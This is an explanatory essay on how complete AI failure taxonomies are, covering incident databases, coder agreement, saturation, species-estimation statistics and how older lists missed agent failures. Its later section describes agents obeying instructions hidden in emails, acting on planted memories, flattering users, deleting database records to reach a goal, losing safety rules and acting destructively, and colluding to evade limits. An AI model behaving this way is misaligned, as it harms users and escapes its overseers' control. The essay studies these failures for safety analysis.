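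The table gives a rough estimate of how many incidents would not have fit the older list. At most 112 + 118 + 9 = 239 incidents have a failure mode from the first three rows. If every incident has at least one failure mode, at least 260 of the 499, or 52 percent, have only failures of use. Few of these would have fit naturally in a list of engineering failures.

An analyst who used the older taxonomy as a general checklist for a new image generator would have overlooked misuse, the largest source of reported harm, though the taxonomy's defenders could fairly say it was never about misuse. The older taxonomy was also built from incidents. Those 283 incidents presumably fit its categories easily, but that fit did not carry over to the next few hundred.

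### A catalogue of responses

The clearest figures come from a study of mitigations, the steps people take to reduce or repair harm, rather than of failures. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) starts with a taxonomy in which MIT researchers sorted 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories with 23 subcategories. It tests whether this list, drawn entirely from literature, describes what people did after real incidents.

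The researchers gathered 9,705 news articles from the AIID, AIAAIC and a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A language model extracted the responses, grouped them and proposed categories, and the researchers compared these by hand with the existing ones. They added nine subcategories, such as court action, financial compensation and switching off a feature. The model then assigned up to five labels to each of the 6,893 articles that described a response.

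Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 fell into the new subcategories, so the original list covered about 60 percent of the labels. The number of subcategories grew by 39 percent, from 23 to 32. Popchanovska and colleagues describe the change as a 67 percent expansion of the original subcategories, but that figure is the number of labels in the new subcategories divided by the number in the original ones.

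The remaining 40 percent is large, but several things probably inflate it. "Usage and access limitations" is a new category, but the old list already had "access management" and "stage deployment", which sound like they could cover some of the same cases. Another new category, "avoidance and denial", covers companies that reject responsibility for a harm, which is a common response but not one a safety framework would have reason to recommend. The sample also consists of articles, so an incident covered by 50 articles could count 50 times.

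The researchers checked the labels on just 300 texts, and counted a label as accurate if they agreed with one another that it belonged. Changing the model's instructions shifted each category's share by only 1 to 3 percentage points, which indicates that the model was consistent but not that its labels were accurate.

These findings support the claim that 13 frameworks can overlap on much of what developers should do and still omit much of what happens after something goes wrong. The findings do not reveal a missing failure mode.

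### Whether coders agree

All these counts depend on people or programs putting incidents in the right place. The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa offers some protection against agreement inflated by a catch-all category. Suppose each of two coders puts 90 percent of incidents into a catch-all and 10 percent into another category. They would agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is only 0.44.

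For RiskNet, a language model drafted labels for 2,285 incidents under several schemes, including an adapted version of the AI Risk Repository's domains. Two experts then revised the labels independently, and a third settled disagreements. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74. If chance agreement were about 0.21, the experts would have differed on roughly one incident in five. They may have agreed partly because both started from the same draft.

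A fine-tuned language model then labelled all 54,386 incidents, less reliably. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program mislabels or misses cases, was 0.58 overall on subdomains. It was 0.37 when averaged over the subdomains so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. This is a serious weakness for finding gaps, because the first examples of a new kind of failure will be rare. Nearly 20 percent of the incidents ended up in "lack of capability or robustness", the broad subdomain that would also hold every failure of the pedestrian detector. Zhang and colleagues say incidents under "Other" may point to emerging risks, so somebody should read those before dismissing them as coding errors.

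In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) measured how often such labels are wrong for each entry. OWASP is an organisation of security practitioners that publishes lists of common risks. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate entries or "out of scope". A human reviewer judged 1,200 of the incidents from the text before seeing the models' votes, which guarded against simply accepting them.

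For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, 93 percent of the models' labels were correct. For weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the lists of numbers that software uses to search text by meaning), only 13 percent were correct, so the raw counts overstate how many real incidents this entry describes. Lambros and Wilson also tried the method on 46 incidents that another group had labelled by hand, and it reproduced only 26 percent of the labels.

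Their "out of scope" answer covers real harms that are not weaknesses in a language model, such as a biased hiring tool, so a large number of these answers would not count against the list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) similarly marks records that fall outside the scope of the security taxonomy it uses.

A high kappa can also come from an easy or very small task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports 0.85, but only for deciding whether to include each of 50 candidate incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect 1.00 for sorting 20 incidents into six classes, with one outside annotator, who had also written a paper that the study cites. Even ignoring that connection, 20 agreements out of 20 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 14 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 incidents in the car maker's log.

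Agreement between coders does not measure coverage. If both coders put the scooter rider under "wrong label", they agree perfectly, even though the list doesn't mention scooters. Coders with a list in front of them and hundreds of reports to get through have good reason to choose the nearest entry. They would notice a poor fit more easily if they read each incident and described it in plain words before opening the list.

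### Causes that reporters cannot see

A news article may not explain why a self-driving car hit a child. The detector may have missed the child or reported the child too late, or the planning software may have failed to act on a correct warning. These are different failure modes with different remedies, and anyone classifying the incident from the article alone must guess which one occurred. Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC has a field for the cause or severity of an incident. Incident databases are therefore much better suited to testing lists of harms than lists of technical failures.

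Li and colleagues had a similar problem even with harms. If a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. When a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, for example, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. The rule is consistent, but it means some of the harms in their data may not have occurred.

Engineers' own records contain more of the information needed to classify incidents. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws on 150 incidents in systems with several interacting AI components, and includes only those with a documented root cause. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects, and companies supplied the other 53 anonymously. The resulting 23 failure modes include some that a customer would have seen only as a service that had stopped working, such as a delay in one tool that spreads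 to others, a program that retries the same step forever, and data that changes type as it passes between components.

However, requiring a known cause excludes failures that the engineers could not explain, and these seem more likely than most to be of a new kind.

### Failures that nobody reports

Both public databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues point out that harms which build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear. They expect the databases to contain too many sensational cases, such as faked videos of famous people, and too few problems that companies discover during development and have no duty to publish. Employees who use AI at work without permission also have a good reason not to report its failures.

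Other failures leave no trace. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the passengers may never know about the failure. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. If monitors miss so many incidents that people later notice, they probably also miss some that nobody notices.

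If 95 percent of reported failures fit a catalogue but only one failure in ten is reported, the reported failures that fit make up 9.5 percent of all failures. The unreported 90 percent might all fit, or none of them might, so the catalogue covers between 9.5 and 99.5 percent of all failures. The true figure is unlikely to be near the lower end, since reported and unreported failures must have a lot in common, but we cannot determine it from the reported incidents alone.

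This bias does not affect evidence of gaps in the same way. If coders find a well-documented failure that a list should contain but doesn't, the list is incomplete regardless of how many other failures went unreported.

### Testing a catalogue that came from incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* summarises its 150 incidents in 23 failure modes, so those modes necessarily cover all 150. Wang and colleagues, partly by accident, tested their catalogue on incidents they had not used to write it. They derived 12 failure modes from 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed someone who used or encountered it. To see how much their search had missed, they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had not retrieved. They found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, and each fitted one of the 12 existing failure modes. They conclude that the taxonomy was "saturated", meaning that more data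 would yield no new entries.

The 23 new incidents are a real test of the 12 failure modes, so their fit is stronger evidence than a perfect fit to the original 695, but the sample is small. If 12 percent of such incidents were of unlisted kinds, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding none among 23. The same team also wrote the failure modes and judged the fit, and the new incidents came from the same databases and period as the old ones. A harder test would keep the 12 failure modes unchanged and have coders who did not help write them classify next year's incidents.

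### Incidents and imagination

Despite these problems, the strongest argument for using incidents is that they are the only check that doesn't depend on what experts can imagine. They can include failures that no one thought possible.

Good evidence supports this argument. Li and colleagues found nothing in the earlier literature describing the magazine editors' problem, and La Malfa and colleagues drew their category of geopolitical and security risks only from real cases, not from any of their 8,356 generated scenarios. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares 2,863 risks that developers named in their models' documentation with the AI Risk Repository and with harms in the AIID. Sidhu and colleagues cite it as an example of how incidents can reveal gaps between what developers expect and what happens.

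But imagination still plays a part. Somebody has to recognise an event as an AI failure before it can enter a database, and a coder has to consider that it might need a new entry in the catalogue. The databases recorded the magazines' trouble only because people recognised the submissions as machine-written and said so publicly.

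## Whether new entries have stopped appearing

Saturation, which Wang and colleagues applied to their 12 failure modes, comes from qualitative research. Several teams have used it to decide when a taxonomy is finished. It is mainly a claim of completeness in the statistical sense, because it suggests the next failure will probably be of a known kind.

The usual method is grounded theory, in which researchers start without hypotheses and develop their categories from the material. They label whatever they notice in a document (open coding), compare new passages with those already labelled, and look for material that might differ from what they have. They stop when new material no longer changes the categories. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop reading, but whether it is also evidence that few failures remain unlisted depends on the material and on which entries the researchers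 count.

### Deep-learning faults

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) set out to list the mistakes people make when they build deep neural networks, such as choosing the wrong loss function. They collected 477 discussions from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 582 bug reports and code changes from the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 documents described a fault specific to deep learning. The researchers read the documents in six rounds, and from the fourth round they also grouped the specific faults under broader categories.

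| Round | Relevant items | New broad categories | New specific faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None yet | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | None yet | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | None yet | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| 5 | 46 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 48 | 0 | 13 |
| Interviews | 226 | 2 | 27 |

The researchers stopped reading documents after the sixth round because it had produced no new broad category. But that round had still produced 13 new specific faults from 48 relevant documents, or more than one for every four. Specific faults are the entries that an engineer can act on, and if the researchers had applied the same rule to these faults, they would have had to continue.

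The team then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners and added another 27 specific faults and two broad categories. One of the new faults, "not enough training data", came up 14 times in the interviews but in none of the 149 documents. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers can't usually solve such a problem by asking a question online or filing a bug report. Reading more of the same websites might therefore never have revealed it. A list based on the documents alone would have had no entry for a shortage of training images, the suspected cause of the missed children in the earlier worksheet.

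Some practical choices by Humbatova and colleagues probably made new entries stop appearing sooner. They took the 1,000 most viewed posts for each of three programming frameworks, and the GitHub projects with the most bug reports, which favours common problems. Coders could also see the existing labels while they worked, which makes reusing a label easier than inventing one. The team concedes that showing the labels goes against the idea of open coding, but they wanted consistent names.

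### What the survey confirmed

The final taxonomy contains 92 specific faults. To validate it, Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers whether they had ever had a problem in each of 15 categories. For 13 of the categories, at least half said they had, and 24 percent had experienced the least common category, missing or wrong layers. Humbatova and colleagues conclude that the developers confirmed the "relevance and completeness" of the categories.

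The answers support the categories' relevance but are almost no evidence that the list is complete. Problems with training data were the most familiar, with 95 percent of developers saying yes. If the researchers had left that category out by mistake, the developers would presumably have given the same answers about the other 14, and 12 of those would still have reached 50 percent.

Only the last question, which asked for problems that the survey had not mentioned, could have revealed a gap. Humbatova and colleagues judged that three of the seven suggestions it drew were general programming errors and one described an effect instead of a cause, and they placed the other three under existing entries. These judgements are plausible, but the researchers were assessing their own list. Developers who left the question blank may also have just wanted to finish the survey. Thirteen of the 21 survey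 respondents were personal contacts of the researchers, as were 12 of the 20 interviewees, so the two groups may have had similar experiences.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses the list as its reference for "possible fault types". But a list of faults that developers had reported by 2019 can't establish which faults are possible.

### Failures of multi-agent systems

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a stricter stopping rule, continuing until further analysis gave no new insights into failure modes. They studied systems in which several AI agents divide up a task and exchange messages. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on 150 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did), which averaged over 15,000 lines each. Their taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 failure modes into three categories. The modes include repeating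 steps, withholding information and stopping too early.

A sample of 150 traces can easily lack a rare failure. Withholding information, the rarest of the 14 modes, makes up 0.85 percent of the failures in a larger set of 1,642 traces. If the original 150 traces contained 300 failures, a mode that made up 0.2 percent of failures would have had a 55 percent chance of never appearing, in which case the experts would have reached saturation without it.

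After saturation, three annotators labelled 15 of the traces in three rounds, discussed their disagreements, and could still add, merge or remove failure modes. They reached a kappa of 0.88, which measures how well they agreed, not how complete the list is.

Cemri and colleagues also tried the finished list on two systems they had not used to build it, and report that it needed no changes. This is a better test, though apparently a small one. Their jointly annotated set contains 21 traces, 15 of them from the earlier rounds, so the new round presumably covered about six. Even if 39 percent of traces contained an unlisted failure, there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding none in six traces. The 1,642 traces don't extend this test, because a language model labelled them using the 14 existing definitions.

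Cemri and colleagues do not claim that MAST covers every failure, and later work supports that caution. They built the list from agents cooperating on programming and mathematics problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's, and derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs. One of these, collusion between buyers, has no obvious place in MAST. Reading more traces of cooperative agents would not have revealed it, because those agents had no competing interests.

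Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that some failures emerge only at scale. For example, an agent that has asked many others for information may file its work before they reply. Researchers who studied only pairs of agents could reach saturation without ever seeing this failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that their own categories reached saturation, but they describe the taxonomy as "not exhaustive" and as stable across the runs in the study. This is easier to defend than a claim of completeness because it specifies where new entries stopped appearing.

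*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures of its own agents with MAST. One of them, in which the agents' estimates converged on a midpoint, does not fit cleanly under any single MAST entry. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Three versions of the AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository has a longer record because its team keeps adding documents. The 2024 figures and version dates come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), except the number of subdomains, which La Malfa and colleagues report. The figures for the 65-document version come from a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, and the latest figures come from Slattery and colleagues.

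| Version | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of entries more than doubled, while the Repository gained only one subdomain, multi-agent risks. The single new subdomain doesn't show that researchers have found all the main kinds of risk, nor does the growth in entries show that many new risks are still appearing.

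The Repository counts the same risk again each time another document lists it. If a new document lists "privacy violations", the Repository gains an entry even though dozens of other documents list the same risk. The slower growth in the latest version is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect the length of the documents' lists. The 22 documents added by April 2025 brought about 38 entries each, and the nine added by December brought about 13 each.

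The number of subdomains has stayed stable mostly because they are broad, so a risk that is new to the literature can fit into an existing one. The nine documents added in December include a taxonomy by Li and colleagues, who list a harm they had not found in earlier literature, "overburdening ecosystems". That harm presumably went into an existing subdomain, since the number stayed at 24.

The published increments also don't match the totals. The December post reports "~200 new AI risk categories" (meaning entries, not subdomains), but 1,725 is only 113 more than 1,612. The increments in the post's version history add up to about 1,870, well above its stated total of "over 1,700". The team may have merged or discarded some entries after counting them, but the post does not explain the difference. To find out whether new risks are still appearing, someone would have to compare the recent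 entries with the older ones and count the recent ones that have no older equivalent.

### Estimating the share not yet seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have not yet caught. They can estimate the number from how often they caught each of the species they did catch. If they caught many species only once, they have probably missed others.

Suppose coders have sorted 1,000 incident reports into 120 kinds of failure. Forty kinds appear once, 20 appear twice and 60 appear more often. The missing mass is the probability that the next report describes a kind not yet seen. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) sets out, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

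*f*₁ / *n* = 40 / 1,000 = 4 percent

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. To see why this works, take one of the 1,000 reports at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have described a new kind of failure only if no other report described the same kind, and that is true of 40 of the 1,000. The next report should have nearly the same chance of being new. With these counts, the sampling error is large enough that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 6 percent.

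A low missing mass doesn't mean that few kinds are missing. The Chao1 estimator addresses their number:

*S* = *S*ₒ + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 120 + 40² / (2 × 20) = 160

Here *S*ₒ is the number of kinds seen, *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice and *S* is the estimated total. Suppose for now that all the rare kinds, including the unseen ones, occur independently and equally often, at an average of λ times each per 1,000 reports. The Poisson distribution then gives *f*₁ = λ*f*₀ and *f*₂ = λ*f*₁ / 2, where *f*₀ is the number of kinds never seen. Since *f*₁ is 40 and *f*₂ is 20, λ is 1 and *f*₀ is also 40.

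If some of the rare kinds are rarer than others, more than 40 are missing, so 160 is a minimum. Forty unseen kinds that share 4 percent of the probability would each account for one report in 1,000 on average. But 4,000 unseen kinds could share the same 4 percent, each accounting for an average of one report in 100,000.

### What the estimates assume

These calculations require a random sample, a stable source and an agreed rule for when two failures are of the same kind. Existing catalogues rarely meet all three requirements.

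News reports are a poor sample because journalists copy one another. If a second newspaper had covered each of the 1,000 incidents, the coders would have 2,000 reports and no kind of failure that appeared only once. The estimated missing mass would fall from 4 percent to zero, although the extra reports described no new failures. Cemri and colleagues chose systems for their different aims and patterns of interaction. This helps find more kinds of failure, but a count from such a sample does not estimate the chance that the next failure in ordinary use will be new.

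Sources also change. Even a perfect random sample of city traffic taken before electric scooters arrived could not have been used to estimate how often detectors would fail on them. Fixing a failure also changes the source, since the repaired system may fail in other ways.

The rule for deciding which cases are the same kind can change the result just as much. If the coders combine the 40 single cases into 20 pairs, treating "misses a child in fog" and "misses an adult in fog" as one kind, no kind appears only once and the missing mass is zero. If they instead split every kind seen twice into two, 80 kinds appear once and the missing mass is 8 percent. In the Repository, even the rarest subdomain, AI welfare, appears in two documents, so the Good-Turing estimate for missing subdomains is zero if we treat each document as an observation. But Slattery and colleagues drew the subdomain boundaries,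 so the zero may mean only that they made each subdomain broad enough to hold entries from several documents.

Software testers can come closer to meeting the conditions. Marcel Böhme developed the comparison between testing and species discovery in *STADS* (2018), and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how it applies to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of test inputs. Each input corresponds to a trapped animal, and a second program identifies its "species", for instance by which of many artificial bugs it reveals. The Good-Turing formula then estimates the chance that the next input will belong to a new species.

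In fuzzing, testers control the sampling and can keep the software unchanged during the test. A program applies a fixed rule for whether two failures are of the same kind. But the estimate applies to the fuzzer's inputs, and users may supply very different ones.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing reasoning to the conditions in which a machine-learning system will operate. It counts conditions with too few examples to support reliable performance, as well as those with none. This extension is useful because one image of a scooter in the training data does not make a detector good at recognising scooters. According to the paper, such estimates have been linked less explicitly to deployment risk in machine learning than to statistics and language modelling.

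*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for gaps in a list without estimating how many there are. Experts list the conditions that might make a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) miss an object, such as another object blocking the view. A statistical model estimates from data how often the lidar misses objects under each combination of these conditions. The method flags scenes that are surprising under the model, and the experts check them for conditions they left out, such as dense traffic. They may instead decide that a scene was an unusual chance event. This method can show that a list is incomplete even when reading more documents would have produced no new entries.

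### Many rare failures

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that developers may not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios if the events that trigger them are heavy-tailed, meaning that many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of all events.

Two hypothetical cars each have one unexpected failure per 1,000 hours, but the first can fail in ten equally likely ways and the second in 100,000. Their makers test each car for 100,000 hours, see 100 failures in each and fix every kind they saw.

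| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures of one kind | 10,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| Kinds seen in testing | 10 | About 100 |
| Kinds not seen | Almost certainly none | About 99,900 |
| Unexpected failures after the fixes | Almost certainly none | One per 1,001 hours |

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a formula for the expected number of unseen kinds. With *K* equally likely kinds and *n* observations, that number is *K*(1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ. For the second car this is 100,000 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about 99,900.

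Testing has made the first car very safe but the second hardly any safer. To halve the second car's failure rate, its makers would need about 69 million hours of testing, even if every fix worked and caused no new problems. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take almost eight years to complete those hours.

The makers can at least use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which car they have. Each of the first car's ten kinds of failure will probably have occurred several times, so its estimate will be close to zero. Almost all of the second car's 100 failures will be of different kinds, so its estimate will be close to 100 percent. Chao1 is less helpful for the second car. If no kind has appeared twice, the formula divides by zero, and if one has, it gives a minimum of about 4,900 kinds, a small fraction of the true number.

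A mixture of the two is harder to recognise from a chart of discoveries because, as *The Statistical Compass* puts it, "slowing does not mean exhaustion". Suppose that half of a third car's failures come from ten common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. Its makers will find about nine new kinds in the first 10,000 hours and about five in the last 10,000. The number will then stay near five for millions of hours because almost every rare failure is of a new kind, though the makers might expect it to keep falling towards zero.

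Simulation does not remove the problem if it relies on the same data. Koopman and Wagner consider a developer with 10 million miles of road tests and 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving. If an event happens once per 100 million miles on average, it has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the recordings and a 90 percent chance of being missing from the road tests. Many different events this rare may together be far more frequent, so Koopman and Wagner want developers to keep gathering evidence after deployment.

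A reasonable objection to the example with 100,000 kinds is that one remedy may deal with many of them. If a second sensor prevented 1,000 kinds of missed object, the makers would not need to see each kind separately. A practical rule would be to treat two failures as the same kind if the same remedy would prevent both. How heavy the tail is would then depend partly on how well the remedies generalise, which the makers would have to test on failures they did not use to design the remedies.

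### Descriptions by people who have not seen the list

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 3,211 failed debates in which AI agents tried to agree on answers to questions or on computer code. A sample of 50 debates contained every broad category and 80.8 percent of the most specific ones, and a sample of 2,000 contained 99.2 percent of the most specific ones. The saturation curve is nearly flat by then, but it measures how quickly a sample recovers labels already in the taxonomy, so a failure that the taxonomy lacks can't lower the percentage.

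In the better test, three annotators described what had gone wrong in each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers then found a specific matching label for 93.4 percent of the errors and a broad one for 98.1 percent. About one error in 15 therefore had no specific label, a much more informative result than the 0.8 percent left over at the end of the curve.

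The share of failures without an entry would probably be higher for debates from elsewhere, because the tested debates seem to come from the same collection that Pitre and colleagues used to build the taxonomy. The result also depends on someone's judgment of whether each description matched a label. Still, the annotators could report failures that were not on the list, so the result is evidence that most failures in systems like those sampled have an entry.

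A similar test with another type of material can help researchers tell whether saturation means they have found most of the failures or only most of those in their sample. Humbatova and colleagues' interviews added 27 faults, which is strong evidence that their documents had not covered most of what developers encounter, whereas finding no new faults would have been good evidence that they had.

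## What older catalogues missed when language models and agents arrived

We can test an old catalogue on failures that happened after it was published, since its writers could not have drawn on them. Two lists, one from 2016 and one from 2019, suit this test because both predate the widespread use of chatbots and AI agents. The test bears on completeness in the incident sense, and also in the useful sense, since an old entry may fit a new failure without having helped anyone to expect it.

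### Five problems and seventeen failure modes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that can lead to accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the surroundings | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
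| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that nobody intended | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking people what is theirs |
| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training environment | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office |

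The older catalogues deliberately left out security, privacy and fairness, but predicted that these problems would grow as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex environments.

The 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues has 17 entries. Eleven are deliberate attacks, which they divide by whether the attacker breaks the usual rules about access:

- Seven attacks need no special access. They are perturbing an input, poisoning the training process, recovering private features from a model (model inversion), finding out whether somebody's record was in the training data (membership inference), copying a model by querying it, reprogramming a model for another task, and using physical objects that fool a model.
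- The other four break those rules. They are a provider recovering a customer's training data, tampering with models that other people download, building in a backdoor, and exploiting ordinary software flaws.

The six unintended failures are reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift, natural inputs that happen to fool the model, common corruptions such as fog or noise, and incomplete testing. Siva Kumar and colleagues revised a first version after working with teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, a standards organisation and governments.

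Siva Kumar and colleagues took three entries from the 2016 paper, which their 2019 document cites and whose vase example it quotes. They left out scalable oversight and safe exploration. Together the two lists contain 19 different entries.

The 2019 list had at least one gap that could be seen without any new technology. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) observed that current research still limited the list, since people understood attacks on supervised classifiers (models that learn to sort inputs from labelled examples) better than other failures. They added that an attacker could tamper with the data a company uses to monitor a model in operation. The model would seem to be getting worse, and the company would waste money retraining it. The closest entry in the 2019 list is poisoning, but Siva Kumar and colleagues define that as contaminating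 the training phase, which doesn't cover tampering with monitoring data.

### Matching the later failures

For this test, an old entry covers a new failure if its definition, as written, describes the failure. It is a stretch if we have to ignore part of the definition, such as the stage at which an attack happens. We also have to set aside "incomplete testing", which means that nobody tested the system in realistic conditions, because one could say that about almost any failure that surprised the system's makers.

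Language models sometimes make up facts, such as a book that does not exist. Distributional shift is the nearest old entry, because a model may invent an answer when a question is unlike its training data. Amodei and colleagues warn of "silent and unpredictable" bad decisions in such cases, which describes a confident invention fairly well. But models also make things up about familiar subjects, so the entry fits only some cases. Reward hacking fits worse, because a model that has learned to produce likely text is not exploiting a loophole when it produces a likely but false sentence.

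Instructions hidden in content are harder to place. Suppose an agent reads a company's emails, and one of them tells it to send confidential documents to a stranger. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Microsoft's 2025 list for agents, explain that the agent may obey because it cannot tell instructions from data. Three entries from 2019 each match part of this:

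- In a perturbation attack, the attacker alters the query. Here the employee's query is untouched.
- In reprogramming, the attacker makes a model do something its makers did not intend. That is the right effect, but it again comes from the attacker's own query.
- In a physical attack, somebody wears glasses that fool a face recognition system. The attacker puts something in the world and waits for the system to look at it, which is the right route, but the result is only a wrong label.

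The old list covers hidden instructions only loosely, by combining the effect of reprogramming with the route of a physical attack. None of its 17 entries mentions instructions embedded in content, presumably because an image classifier does not follow instructions.

Flattery fits fairly well under reward hacking, which Siva Kumar and colleagues define as a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people like agreement, a chatbot that praises a bad business plan gets a good rating without helping anyone. Here the rating is the stated reward and useful advice is the true one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, also put reward hacking and sycophancy (the usual technical term for flattery) in the same category. The problem of scalable oversight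 also helps explain flattery, because developers use ratings partly to avoid the expense of checking every piece of advice.

An agent's use of tools can go wrong in at least two ways. The agent may do damage while pursuing a legitimate goal. Bryan and colleagues describe one that has to add new entries to a database, notices that space is running out and deletes all the existing entries. This is a side effect in the old sense, with the records in place of the vase. An agent may also pass the wrong information to a tool, for example by emailing the wrong person. Neither old list has an entry for this kind of mistake by a system with a sensible goal. Li and colleagues call it the most common failure when an agent carries out its plan, and they cite a benchmark in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9 percent of the time.

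If an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, the agent may act on it weeks later. Poisoning also introduces bad data that causes bad behaviour later, but the 2019 definition restricts it to training. One example given for poisoning is still close to the newer failure. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from past conversations, which let users corrupt it.

In the other memory failure, an agent loses its safety rules during normal operation, without any attacker. No older catalogue has an entry for this. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software summarises an agent's earlier work when the space fills up. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent carries on without confirming. Li and colleagues report that real agents have taken destructive actions after losing instructions in this way.

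Finally, some failures involve several agents. An agent may accept orders from an impostor, or its mistake may spread to other agents that rely on it. Agents may also work together to get around limits that apply to each one separately. Neither list covers these failures, because the 2016 list uses the example of an office robot that works alone, and every entry on the 2019 list concerns a single system.

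| Later failure | Closest old entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | Distributional shift | By stretching |
| Obeying instructions hidden in content | Reprogramming; physical attacks | By stretching |
| Flattering users | Reward hacking | Covered |
| Doing damage with a tool to reach a goal | Side effects | Covered |
| Using a tool wrongly by mistake | None | Not covered |
| Acting on false memories that an attacker planted | Poisoning | By stretching |
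| Losing a safety instruction in a summary | None | Not covered |
| Trusting an impostor or passing on another agent's mistake | None | Not covered |
| Working with other agents to evade limits | None | Not covered |

The old lists cover two of the nine cases, cover three more only if their categories are read broadly, and miss four. These numbers depend on how the failures are divided. Treating all mistakes with tools as one case, for example, would remove a row. But the old lists would still miss the failures among agents under any reasonable division.

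### New abilities, new entries

Spring and colleagues argue that such gaps appear because the world changes. Buildings became vulnerable to aeroplanes only when people invented aeroplanes, even though the buildings themselves had not changed. Similarly, a sticker on a stop sign was not a danger to machine-learning systems before there were self-driving cars.

By this argument, leaving corrupted agent memory off the 2019 list was not a mistake, because hardly any agents with memory existed then. The argument does not excuse leaving out tampering with monitoring data, which was already possible.

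Bryan and colleagues built Microsoft's 2025 list around five abilities that agents typically have: making decisions on their own, observing their environment, acting on it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. An image classifier can at most observe its environment. Most of the uncovered rows in the table involve one of the other four abilities, which suggests that a list is likely to need review when systems gain a new ability.

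Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected future systems. It draws on three sources: attacks that the company's red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) had tried on Microsoft's agents, review by experts across the company, and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy has 27 entries, of which ten are "novel" and 17 are "existing" failure modes that matter more for agents. The novel entries include impersonating an agent and an organisation losing knowledge because it leaves too much work to agents.

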